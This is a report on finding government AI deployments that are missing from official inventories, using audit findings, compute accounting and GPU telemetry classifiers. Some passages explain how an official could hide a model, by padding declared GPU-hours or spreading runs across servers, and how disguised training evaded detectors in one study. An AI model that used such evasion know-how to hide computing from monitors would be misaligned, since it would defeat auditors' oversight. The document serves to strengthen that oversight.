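# Finding undeclared government AI deployments through computing, network and spending records

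## What counts as an undeclared AI deployment

An undeclared AI deployment is an AI model that a government body runs, or that someone else runs for it, and that is missing from every public or restricted inventory that should list it. An inventory is the list of AI uses that an agency must compile and partly publish. In the United States, most civilian federal agencies update theirs every year. The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

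Agencies compile these lists themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But running a model also takes chips, electricity, money and usually a network connection, and each of these leaves records. How much could an auditor learn from those records if an official ran a model and told nobody?

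What counts as undeclared matters because nobody can apply the rules on government AI to a copy they don't know exists. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually cited as M-25-21. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, assess its effects on people, and switch it off if it falls short.

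### What it takes to run a model

An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers that its developer sets by training it on data. Training creates or changes a model, and inference uses it to produce answers. The weights are stored as ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on machines they control and sell access over the network.

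Most large models run on GPUs, chips originally built for graphics. The GPUs have to hold the weights in their own memory while the model runs, so the 140-gigabyte model needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and more if many people use it at once. Data centres commonly install GPUs in servers of eight. The basic unit of AI computing is the GPU-hour, or one GPU in use for one hour. An eight-GPU server can supply at most 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours in a thirty-day month.

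The server draws power whenever it is on, and more when it is busy. If its users are elsewhere, it needs a network connection to receive their prompts (typed questions or instructions) and send back answers. A server with no outside connection can still run a model if someone has physically brought in the weights. Someone also has to pay to buy the server, rent GPUs by the hour or buy access to a vendor's model.

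Different people keep the resulting records. Property staff log the purchase of a server. The chips and servers produce telemetry, such as readings of utilisation, memory use and temperature. The utility or the building manager reads an electricity meter. An off-chip meter is a sensor outside the computer, for example on its power cable, and the operator's software cannot alter it. Network equipment can log egress, the data that leaves an organisation's network. When an agency signs a contract, its finance staff record an obligation, which is a legal commitment to spend appropriated money.

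Compute accounting compares the computing that took place with the computing that declared work explains. The eight-GPU server has 5,760 available GPU-hours. If the GPUs were idle for 2,000 of those hours and declared work explains 3,000, then 760 GPU-hours are unexplained. That figure is only as reliable as the telemetry behind it, and an administrator (a person whose account can create, change or delete systems, other accounts and often logs) may be able to rewrite the readings. So it matters a great deal whether a record is in separate custody, meaning that it is held by someone whom the person under audit can neither command nor overrule.

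### The duty to keep an inventory

President Trump created the duty in December 2020 with the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which required agencies to prepare a yearly inventory of their current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI and to publish it as far as law and policy allowed. Two years later, Congress put a similar duty into the Advancing American AI Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Responsibility of Director*. The Act's inventory clause lasts only five years and expires by February 2028. Unless Congress renews it, the duty will then depend on the order and OMB's guidance, both of which a president can withdraw without Congress.

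M-25-21 appears to be the guidance in force in late 2026. It was still on the White House list of OMB memoranda in July 2026, and no later title on that list looks like a replacement. Oversight on the same subjects has continued. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that an inspector general had told the Small Business Administration to set up an AI governance board and to classify its high-impact uses better. (An inspector general is the internal watchdog of a US agency, who reports to its head and to Congress.)

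OMB issues detailed instructions each year. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and post public versions by 28 January 2026. Agencies had to list uses at every stage, from development or purchase through pilot and full operation to retirement. This applied whether the AI stood alone or was part of another system, and whether the agency or a third party had developed or bought it. Agencies in doubt about a use were to include it.

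The inventories list "use cases", however, rather than models or machines. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance an agency's mission. One use case may involve several models, and one server may support a dozen use cases. OMB's template has fields for the vendor's name, the AI's outputs and the system's authorization to operate, which is the security approval required for federal information systems. It has no field for the number of GPUs, their location, the hours they run or what they cost. An auditor with 760 unexplained GPU-hours therefore cannot look them up in an inventory. Someone must first estimate how much computing each entry should need, and the authorization to operate is almost the only information linking an entry to a particular system.

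Collective entries also make it harder to tell which deployments have been declared. An agency may file one entry for all its offices for each of 20 widespread uses, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports, unless the use is high-impact. People use general-purpose language models for much the same tasks, and use of these models has grown fastest. At 11 agencies, uses of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO, 2025).

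### What the duty leaves out

A model counts as undeclared only if some inventory has to include it, so a secret model that is exempt does not count. Congress exempted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies outright. At every other agency, AI is exempt while it is used as a component of a national security system. Executive Order 13960 also leaves room for an agency to decide for itself which of its systems count as defence or national security systems, so an agency under suspicion could exempt its own systems.

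Agencies also need not list research unless it aims at a particular application for agency use, the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has approved its move into operations. The legal definition of "agency" leaves a less obvious gap. According to a footnote in OMB's M-25-21, the term excludes government-owned facilities operated by contractors, including laboratories engaged in national defence research.

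OMB's current instructions go further than the 2020 order on sensitive uses. An agency must report a sensitive civilian use to OMB and may then withhold it from the public version on grounds such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. It may not withhold a use to hide inefficiency, error or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required agencies to compile a separate annual inventory of high-impact AI uses in national security systems and report it to the president's national security adviser. President Trump ended this requirement in June 2026 by rescinding the underlying memorandum and its guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director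 of OMB 90 days to issue a new policy with reporting requirements.

That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether they met it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum contains no framework to replace the old one. That is correct, although the president did order others to write part of one. Until such a policy is in force, it is hard to name a government-wide list that should include a military or intelligence model. Individual departments may keep their own lists, and a model missing from one of those would still count as undeclared.

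### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Many deployments that look undeclared from outside have another explanation, such as a lawful secret system that is listed in a restricted inventory but not in the public one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025, and that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research. Anyone who checked the agency's computers against its public list would find no entry for about half of its active AI work, but that absence would not show that any of it was undeclared. Only someone with access to the restricted list can tell whether a missing system was declared, and auditors' access to such lists is a problem in itself.

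An employee who pastes a draft letter into a commercial chatbot from a private account may well break the agency's data rules, but this is not an agency deployment, because the vendor is serving a private customer and the agency has not arranged for anything to run. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. OMB's definition of a use case does not mention permission, and if a whole office comes to depend on the chatbot for its daily work, the agency is using AI in any ordinary sense and should list it.

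Clerical omissions are common and harder to separate, because they literally fit the definition. GAO found that 43 uses in the IRS inventory had begun before August 2022, when the agency first published a list, but were not added to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. A tool to spot possible insider threats among users of IRS systems was in development from November 2022 but was not added until June 2025. IRS officials attributed some of the delays to changing requirements and the time it took to explain them to staff. GAO also found several AI tools that were missing from the inventory altogether. Officials said the agency had contracted for these tools to help build criminal cases.

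These count as omissions because the people responsible discussed the tools when auditors asked, and the IRS agreed to fix its process. In this report, an undeclared deployment is one that the people responsible knowingly leave off the list. Chip counts and power bills can at most reveal a model without an entry, not whether anyone knew it was missing, and most such cases will probably be innocent. Any test based on these records must therefore be judged partly by its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags.

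The last kind of undeclared deployment is a declared system put to an undeclared use. Suppose an agency lists a model that sorts public comments on draft regulations, and an official then uses it to sort employees by their political views. Inventories are organized by use case, so the new use needs its own entry, and omitting it is a breach. The weights, the server and the contract are all accounted for, so unless the extra work noticeably increases the hours of server use, the evidence is in the prompts and answers, if anyone has kept them.

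### Four test cases

The four invented cases below test each kind of record. They differ in who holds the weights, who owns the chips and how much computing they use.

| Case | What happens | Who holds the weights | Who owns the GPUs | Most GPU-hours in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One eight-GPU server in an agency data centre runs a model with public weights | The agency | The agency | 5,760 |
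| B | An official rents GPUs in the agency's cloud account and runs a model on them | The agency, on the provider's disks | The cloud provider | Depends on how many the official rents |
| C | A contractor sends agency work to a vendor's model | The vendor | The vendor or its cloud provider | Unknown to the agency |
| D | A team trains a model for months on a government cluster of 1,000 GPUs | The government | The government | 720,000 |

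At a civilian agency, case A clearly falls under the duty, even if the agency calls the server a pilot, because pilots belong in the inventory too. An official would have a weak case for putting a model that only drafts text under the agency's collective entry for drafting, because OMB justifies those entries by the spread of off-the-shelf commercial products, and this model runs from downloaded weights on a private server. The weights are free, so no vendor bills the agency for the model.

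In case B, an outside company meters the GPUs and charges for them, so there is a record that the official did not write. But the charge appears on an account that may already pay for a lot of legitimate computing.

The agency in case C has neither the model weights nor the chips, and its financial records may show only a contract for services. It still has to list the use, because OMB's instructions cover AI that a third party buys or develops on the agency's behalf. The contractor may be the only party that knows both which model it used and for whom.

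Case D uses 125 times as much computing per month as case A, and it is the easiest of the four to detect and perhaps to excuse. Training counts as a use because OMB's "pre-deployment" stage includes development. But the team could describe its work as basic research, and contractors operate most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which house several of the government's largest computers. Case D is an undeclared deployment only if the cluster belongs to a civilian agency that runs it directly, and the team is building a particular tool for that agency to use outside any national security system. Case D is assumed to meet these conditions from here on.

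## How complete the official inventories are

An auditor looking for undeclared AI compares what an agency runs with what it has listed, so every gap in the list becomes a false lead. Gaps were common in the early lists. In a December 2023 review, GAO faulted 15 of 20 inventories. The review covered 23 of the 24 major federal agencies and left out the Department of Defense. GAO had already published reports on that department, including one in March 2022 that called on it to improve its inventory process.

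GAO checked each agency's public inventory, and the version sent to OMB, against the government's template. It ran electronic tests for obvious errors and looked for empty fields, duplicates and entries that did not belong. Five agencies had supplied all the required information for every use they reported. Others had left out details such as the stage a use had reached, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

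Checks like these cannot detect a system that nobody reported. When GAO called five inventories comprehensive, it meant that the agencies had filled in the form for the uses they reported. GAO could not tell from its method whether they had reported every use. Three of the 23 agencies reported no AI. The Small Business Administration (SBA) was presumably one of them, since it was among the 23 and its officials later said they had believed they had nothing to publish. However, the SBA had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes.

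GAO told the 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but progress was slow as of mid-2024. GAO noted that the Department of Homeland Security had submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but that list had gaps too. The Agriculture and Energy departments were aiming for December 2024. GAO had counted about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies, only about 200 of them in operation. The 2025 inventories list three times as many uses at 56 agencies, and OMB has rewritten its instructions. The result of 5 in 20 therefore describes short, early lists and does not measure today's error rate.

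### Entries with little in them

Later audits of single agencies were more thorough. At the IRS, GAO checked whether required fields were complete and dates were consistent, then looked for missing uses by reading other documents and interviewing officials. The IRS inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries, some of which may have been inactive. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status, such as active or paused.

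The IRS's entries were incomplete partly by choice. After losing staff in early 2025, the agency suspended its quality reviews and began to accept entries that gave only a name, some contacts and a business unit. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. This is a sensible choice for finding undeclared deployments, because even a bare entry gives an auditor someone to call. But a bare entry gives no basis for estimating how much computing the AI use should need.

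Declared AI uses are also poorly documented. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS. Programme managers and data scientists told the inspector general's staff that they had checked the quality of the data behind their models, but the staff found documents on testing for only one of five declared uses. An auditor who needs to know what a declared model should be doing on a server may therefore have to rely on the memory of the people who run it.

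The published totals are roughly consistent. Subtracting the 65 exempt uses from the 126 active ones leaves 61, the same number of IRS uses that FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, counted in the inventory the Treasury Department released in January 2026. The match may be partly luck, because the two lists date from different months and the IRS added and retired uses in between. This kind of check is still useful, because anyone with access to the restricted list can subtract the exempt uses and see whether the rest appear in the public inventory.

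### Uses that nobody asked about

The SBA is the clearest case of an agency failing to publish an inventory. It released none for 2021 to 2024, and its first public inventory appeared on 12 March 2026. This history comes from GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a May 2026 audit for which GAO interviewed officials and obtained an internal list.

For the first three years the SBA reported no AI because it had looked only in the office of its chief information officer, and the fraud system was outside that office. In 2024 the agency introduced a central form for collecting uses from every office, compiled an internal list of 21 and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it never published that inventory. Officials could not explain why, or say whether the agency had submitted the list to OMB. The people responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions.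 In March 2025 the agency paused all its AI uses, and the inventory it published a year later contained seven early-stage projects.

Six months after that, the SBA's inspector general found another omission. Bracken reported that the inventory did not include a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot appears to be connected with a $300,000 contract that the agency signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Federal contracting documents describe the contract as a fraud prevention pilot. If the two are connected, the pilot was on record two months before the inventory came out. The omission may be innocent, because the March inventory covered 2025 and a pilot that began in January could belong in the next one. SBA managers discussed the pilot openly with the inspector general and disputed only whether it was high-impact. The inspector general also told the agency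 to set up a process for collecting AI uses from all its offices, although officials had told GAO that they introduced one in 2024.

Agencies know even less about AI that someone else runs for them. The IRS uses a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. In a separate 2025 audit, GAO found that the IRS inventory omitted ID.me's AI, which includes biometric identification. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. This is case C without any intention to hide, since the agency could not have listed a use it did not know about.

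Searching contracts could find AI that is missing from the inventory, but as of May 2025 the IRS had not done this, and an official told GAO that thousands of documents remained unexamined. Procurement staff pointed out that a keyword search would miss some contracts, because a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. But an official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible. The IRS also had contract-management software, listed in the AI inventory, with an AI-enabled search of the full text.

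Inventories can miss many systems when agencies don't know what their employees use. In 2021 GAO sent a questionnaire about facial recognition to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen said they used the technology in criminal investigations, and GAO reported that all 14 used systems belonging to organisations outside the federal government. Only one of them knew which outside systems its employees were using.

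The other 13 agencies had to find out by asking their employees, and the answers were unreliable. In a Marketplace interview, *Not even the government knows the full extent* (2021), Gretta Goodwin, who led GAO's work, described an agency whose officials first said that their employees did not use outside systems. The officials then polled the employees and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. HSToday reported that field staff at another agency answered from memory, and that officials there could not promise GAO a complete account.

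Asking new groups of people revealed most of the omissions in these audits. The SBA asked offices outside its technology department, the facial recognition poll reached the officers who ran the searches, and GAO spoke to the people responsible for the tools at the IRS. This works when people have forgotten a rule or never knew it applied to them. An official who is hiding a model will answer no, and in 2021 GAO relied on the answers of the 28 agencies that did not report using facial recognition for investigations.

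Officials in the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit gave two possible reasons for leaving out tools that gather information online to build criminal cases. They said that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that they might have left uses out because listing them would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. If the second reason was the real one, the unit left the tools out knowingly, although the officials told GAO about the omission and planned to add seven uses. No other omission in these audits comes as close to deliberate concealment. GAO suggested that the IRS put a brief, general entry in the main internal inventory and keep the details in a separate one. An auditor would then know that a system existed and whom to ask about it.

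### Declared tools, undeclared work

An inventory can also list a tool but omit some of its uses. The IRS had a model for choosing tax returns to audit for research purposes. Two other business units then began using it to choose returns for audits meant to catch noncompliance, but the agency kept all these uses under one entry. GAO argued that the new uses needed their own entries because they affected different taxpayers and might carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed because the goals were similar. OMB's definition of a use case as a "specific scenario" leaves room for the IRS's position, but GAO's argument is stronger because choosing a return for research differs from choosing it on suspicion.

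The problem is much greater with general-purpose chatbots. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* examined how medical staff were using them. Two employees had made an application for sharing prompts, and the inspectors read all 135 prompts in it. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

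These numbers cover only prompts that people chose to share, so they do not show what proportion of chatbot use is clinical or how many notes the chatbots have written. VA could not supply either figure because it had no way to measure clinical use or tell which medical records AI had helped to write. The inspectors also searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, since the system had no category for AI and staff could report an error without noting that a chatbot was involved.

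The inspectors criticized VA for not identifying the chatbots as high-impact, not for leaving them off its inventory. VA had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts notes. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors disagreed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may end up in a patient's record. If the inspectors are right, using the chatbots to draft clinical notes should have its own inventory entry, since OMB's collective entries do not cover high-impact uses. VA has agreed to consider which safeguards should apply and has set itself a deadline of April 2027.

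Using AI to write a clinical note looks much the same in chip counts and power readings as using it to write a holiday rota. The inspectors identified the clinical work from shared prompts, which they could read only because two employees had built a place to put them. VA's health programme offices and field staff may also develop or buy AI without formal approval from either of the teams that coordinate AI.

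### How often a flag would be right

Even a fairly accurate test can flag more innocent omissions than deliberate ones. Suppose an auditor has found 1,000 AI runs with no inventory entry, and officials deliberately hid 10 of them. The other 990 were left out for innocent reasons, such as a forgotten pilot project or a misunderstood contract. Suppose also that a test, based on electricity use or network traffic for example, catches 90% of the hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

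| | Runs without an entry | Runs the test flags |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately hidden | 10 | 9 |
| Innocently omitted | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

The test flags about 58 runs, of which 9 are hidden, so a flag is right about 15% of the time (9 ÷ 58.5), although the test sounds quite accurate. An auditor who treated each flag as proof would accuse about 50 offices of hiding something they had merely failed to write down, and would miss one of the ten that were hiding something.

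The general formula makes it easier to try other assumptions. If *p* is the share of unlisted runs that someone has hidden, *c* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the chance that a flag is right is

*pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *p*. It would be below 2% if officials hid one run in 1,000, and nearly half if they hid 50. The audits above give no reliable value for *p*, because they depended largely on documents and answers that the agencies supplied, and an auditor who works that way will mostly find omissions that people are willing to admit. The audits therefore can't show that deliberate concealment is rare, but they show that innocent omissions are common enough to make false alarms a serious problem.

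### What better inventories would change

Now suppose that the agencies add entries for 900 of the 990 innocent runs. That leaves 100 runs without an entry, including the 10 hidden ones. The same test flags 9 hidden runs and 4.5 innocent ones, so 67% of its flags are now correct.

Getting the same result by improving the test would be hard. Raising its catch rate from 90% to 100% would hardly help, because still only 17% of flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than half a percent. That would improve only one test, whereas auditors would use the same corrected inventory to check chip counts, power readings, network logs and cloud bills. For most agencies, completing the inventory is probably the cheapest way to make all these records more useful.

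This works only if an auditor can match a flagged run to its entry. Suppose a test flags the eight-GPU server in case A, and the agency has declared a document-summarising tool that runs on it. If the entry names the server, the auditor can check whether the tool explains the flagged run and can often close the matter quickly. If the entry gives only the tool's name and a business unit, someone has to call the unit to find out where the tool runs. A useful entry would name the model, the server or cloud account it runs on and the GPU-hours it should need in a month. Adding these fields to OMB's template would create some work. It would also create some security risk, since a list of servers would interest attackers, so the fields would belong in the restricted version.

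Agencies would also have to collect entries differently. The SBA's experience suggests asking every office. The IRS's suggests also searching contracts, because an office may not know that a service it pays for involves AI. Restricted uses need at least a general entry that auditors can see.

However, an official who wants to hide a model could exploit the better inventory by overstating how much computing a declared tool uses. In the earlier example, 760 GPU-hours on an eight-GPU server were unexplained. If the summarising tool needs 740 GPU-hours a month and the official declares 1,500, the extra 760 cover the hidden model's use and no hours remain unexplained. To catch this, someone would have to compare the declared hours with the amount of summarising the tool does, or with what similar tools need at other agencies.

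## Counting chips and the hours they work

An official could hide an undeclared AI deployment by overstating how much computing a declared tool needs. Compute accounting, which researchers have developed to help countries verify agreements on AI, is a way to check such claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as verifying how much AI computing an organisation has used and that declared uses account for a high fraction of it.

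The term used to mean less. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used it for estimating how much computing a cloud customer had consumed. That estimate sets an upper limit on the size of any single job, so it can show whether the customer could have trained a very large model. It can't show whether the customer has declared all its work. Finding an undeclared deployment takes the comparison in the newer definition, which comes down to one line:

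*capacity = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder*

For the eight-GPU server with 760 unexplained GPU-hours, this gives 5,760 = 3,000 + 2,000 + 760. An auditor can only calculate the remainder by subtraction, so every error in the other figures affects it. If an agency still lists a GPU that broke months ago, 720 hours a month will look unexplained. If someone records 500 busy hours as idle, the remainder will be 500 hours too low.

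### Where the figures come from

Inspectors can estimate computing capacity from a chip register, which lists GPUs by serial number, location and owner. Baker and colleagues note that listing every chip is not strictly necessary but makes verification easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech way to start, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure declared chips stay there.

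A GPU that is missing from the register is also missing from the capacity figure, so the accounts balance without it. If the official in case A had never registered the server, its 5,760 GPU-hours would not appear in the remainder. To find the server, someone would have to walk through the data centre and look up each machine in the register. Starting from the register and looking for each machine would not find it, because that check only reveals registered servers that are missing from the data centre.

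Random checks are much more likely to catch large omissions than small ones. If 50 of an agency's 1,000 servers are unregistered, an inspector who checks 60 servers chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one server is unregistered, the chance falls to 6%. Inspectors need other evidence, such as electricity records, to find a server room that appears on no register.

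Figures for declared work usually start with the job scheduler, a program that queues users' jobs on a shared cluster and assigns GPUs to them. Its log typically shows the user's account, the number of GPUs, the start and end times, and a job name chosen by the user. An auditor can add up the hours by project and compare them with the declarations, although a name like "test7" doesn't show what the job was for. The log covers only jobs that went through the scheduler. A standalone server like the one in case A may not have a scheduler, and a model on it may start when the machine does and run until someone stops it.

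A scheduler log records how long GPUs are reserved, while utilisation readings record how long they are busy. If a researcher reserves eight GPUs for ten hours and they are busy for six, the log shows 80 GPU-hours and the readings show 48. An auditor who takes declared work from the log and idle time from the readings will count the other 32 GPU-hours as both, which could hide an undeclared job of that size.

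The standard utilisation reading on NVIDIA's GPUs is the share of time in which the chip was running anything, so even a small task can produce a reading of 100%. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may be performing calculations at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its maximum rate. GPU-hours are therefore only a rough guide to how much work a chip has done, though they are easy to count and cloud companies bill by them.

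### Why honest accounts fail to balance

One way to check a declaration is to calculate how many GPU-hours the declared job should have needed. Baker and colleagues suggest a formula of this kind:

*hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × assumed utilisation)*

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication or an addition. Suppose each GPU in case D's cluster can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The agency has declared a training job of 3.6 × 10²³ operations, which would take 100,000 GPU-hours at full speed. Real training is slower, commonly about half the maximum rate, so an auditor who assumes 50% would accept 200,000 GPU-hours for the job.

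If the team's software reached only 40%, the job took 250,000 hours, and the team cannot account for 50,000 hours of legitimate work. If the auditor instead assumed 40% for everyone, a team that reached 50% would finish in 200,000 hours but receive credit for 250,000, leaving 50,000 hours it could use for something else. Baker and colleagues propose using a realistic estimate of good performance and helping slower operators reach it. This would reduce the problem, though an agency may not want an auditor's advice on rewriting its software.

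Repeated computation causes another mismatch. Training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, because this can be faster than fetching them from memory. The chip performs these operations twice, but a declaration based on the model's design counts them once. An auditor who estimates the chip's operations from outside, for example from its power draw, will therefore find more than the team declared. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the repetition, but a strict cap would make training less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so comparing declared and estimated operations directly works better for inference.

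Crashes also waste GPU-hours. Suppose a training job uses all 1,000 GPUs in case D's cluster and saves its progress every two hours. A crash loses an hour of work on average, or 1,000 GPU-hours. One crash a day would waste 30,000 GPU-hours in a month, which is more than 4% of the cluster's capacity. A team that declares only the finished model leaves these hours out, perhaps unintentionally.

People also keep poor records. They charge jobs to projects that have ended, share accounts and forget what a test was for. After they leave, there may be nobody who can explain an old entry, just as nobody at the Small Business Administration could explain why its 2024 AI inventory never appeared.

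### What fits inside five percent

Suppose the accounts for case D's 1,000 GPUs look like this after thirty days:

| | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 720,000 | 100% |
| Declared work | 540,000 | 75% |
| Idle time | 144,000 | 20% |
| Unexplained remainder | 36,000 | 5% |

A 5% remainder in this cluster's accounts is 36,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 50 GPUs day and night for the whole month. An auditor might still be pleased with that result, given the many ways honest accounts go wrong. If case A's server were one of the cluster's 125 eight-GPU servers, it could use at most 5,760 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of capacity, so six such servers would fit within the remainder.

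Baker and colleagues designed their compute accounting methods for thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so even case D is at or below the bottom of that range. They do not claim that the methods work at this scale, and they warn that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of sensors placed outside the chips.

Keeping separate accounts for each server would help a good deal. Up to all 5,760 hours on Case A's server would then be unexplained, which is easy to notice. The official could respond by running the model on many servers for a small part of each day. This would be easier with a small model than a large one, because repeatedly loading 140 gigabytes of weights wastes time.

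How much the remainder matters depends on what someone could do with it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly two operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A GPU like those in case D, working at a tenth of its maximum rate, could process about 2.6 million tokens an hour. The 760 unexplained GPU-hours on the eight-GPU server would then cover about two billion tokens, enough for an official to screen two million personnel files of 1,000 tokens each.

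The same number of GPU-hours can also do more work each year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that drop came entirely from using less computing, a task that takes 36,000 GPU-hours today would take about 2,800 a year from now, which is roughly four GPUs running all month. To notice the task, an auditor of case D's cluster would have to cut the margin of error from 5% to less than 0.4%.

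This overstates the problem for an existing cluster, because part of the fall probably comes from newer chips and lower prices. But even if the computing needed fell only threefold a year, the margin would have to shrink to about 1.7% after one year and 0.6% after two, and record-keeping is unlikely to improve that fast. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a fixed level of AI capability from spreading, and see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models. Such oversight is less useful for finding undeclared government deployments, since an official who wants to sort documents may find last year's model good enough.

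### Recognising training from a chip's readings

The pattern of a chip's readings might expose a small job even if the total hours can't. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a GPU's built-in readings reveal that it is training a model. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's management software provides without noticeably slowing the chip: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing to and from the GPU. None of these readings exposes the model's weights or the text it processes.

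The researchers took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. For the main result, they divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. Their classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, combined the votes of 400 decision trees.

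The classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training 98.2% of the time when tested on runs that the researchers had not used to build it. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. When the researchers built it without any data from one GPU model and then tested it on undisguised work on that model, it was right more than 99% of the time.

Training is recognisable because it involves an extra step. After the model produces an output, the computer works out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it. However, how hard the chip is working at a single moment is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to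 memory traffic within the range for training, so the classifier needed to use changes over time.

The training runs included 421 disguised to look like inference or other work. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds and improved the classifier after each round. To test it against an unforeseen disguise, they left one family out of the examples, rebuilt the classifier and tested it on that family. Detection averaged 92.2%. It was at least 99.6% for disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging for detecting case D.

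The disguises hardest to detect came from the final round, when the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. The rebuilt classifier caught only 43% to 87% of these when it had no examples of that disguise, but caught all of them when it did. An agency using such a classifier would therefore have good reason to keep its details secret and continue looking for new disguises.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is low for an experiment but would cause problems in an audit. If 10 of an agency's 1,000 GPU servers were secretly training models and the rest were running inference, only about a quarter of the flagged servers would be training models. The auditor could require stronger evidence before flagging a server, but would then miss more training. Repeated checks might also help, unless the same inference job triggers a false alarm every time.

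All these results depend on Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that nobody can switch the readings off or replace them with false ones. They say that preventing such tampering would require protections built into the chips if the suspect runs the hardware. This would apply to an agency's own administrator. The tests were also small compared with case D, since no run used more than eight GPUs. They did not include servers that answer many users at once, which is how an agency would normally run a chatbot.

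### When the hidden work is inference

Verification research focuses on training because much of the regulation it is meant to support does too. Until January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Case D's whole cluster, running at 40% of its maximum rate, would take about eight years to perform that many. The inventory rules for agencies have no such threshold, and they also cover inference.

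Even a perfect training detector would not flag the server in case A, because nobody is training anything on it. In case D, the auditor would learn something new from a flag if the agency had declared only inference or scientific simulations on the cluster, but not if it had also declared a training project. Rahman and Tajdari did not attempt the harder task of distinguishing an undeclared model's inference from a declared model's.

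Rahman and Tajdari have come closer with WAVE, a system that uses more detailed hardware measurements, 24 in all, to identify families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. Taking these measurements adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. That is too slow for constant monitoring, but spot checks may still be possible.

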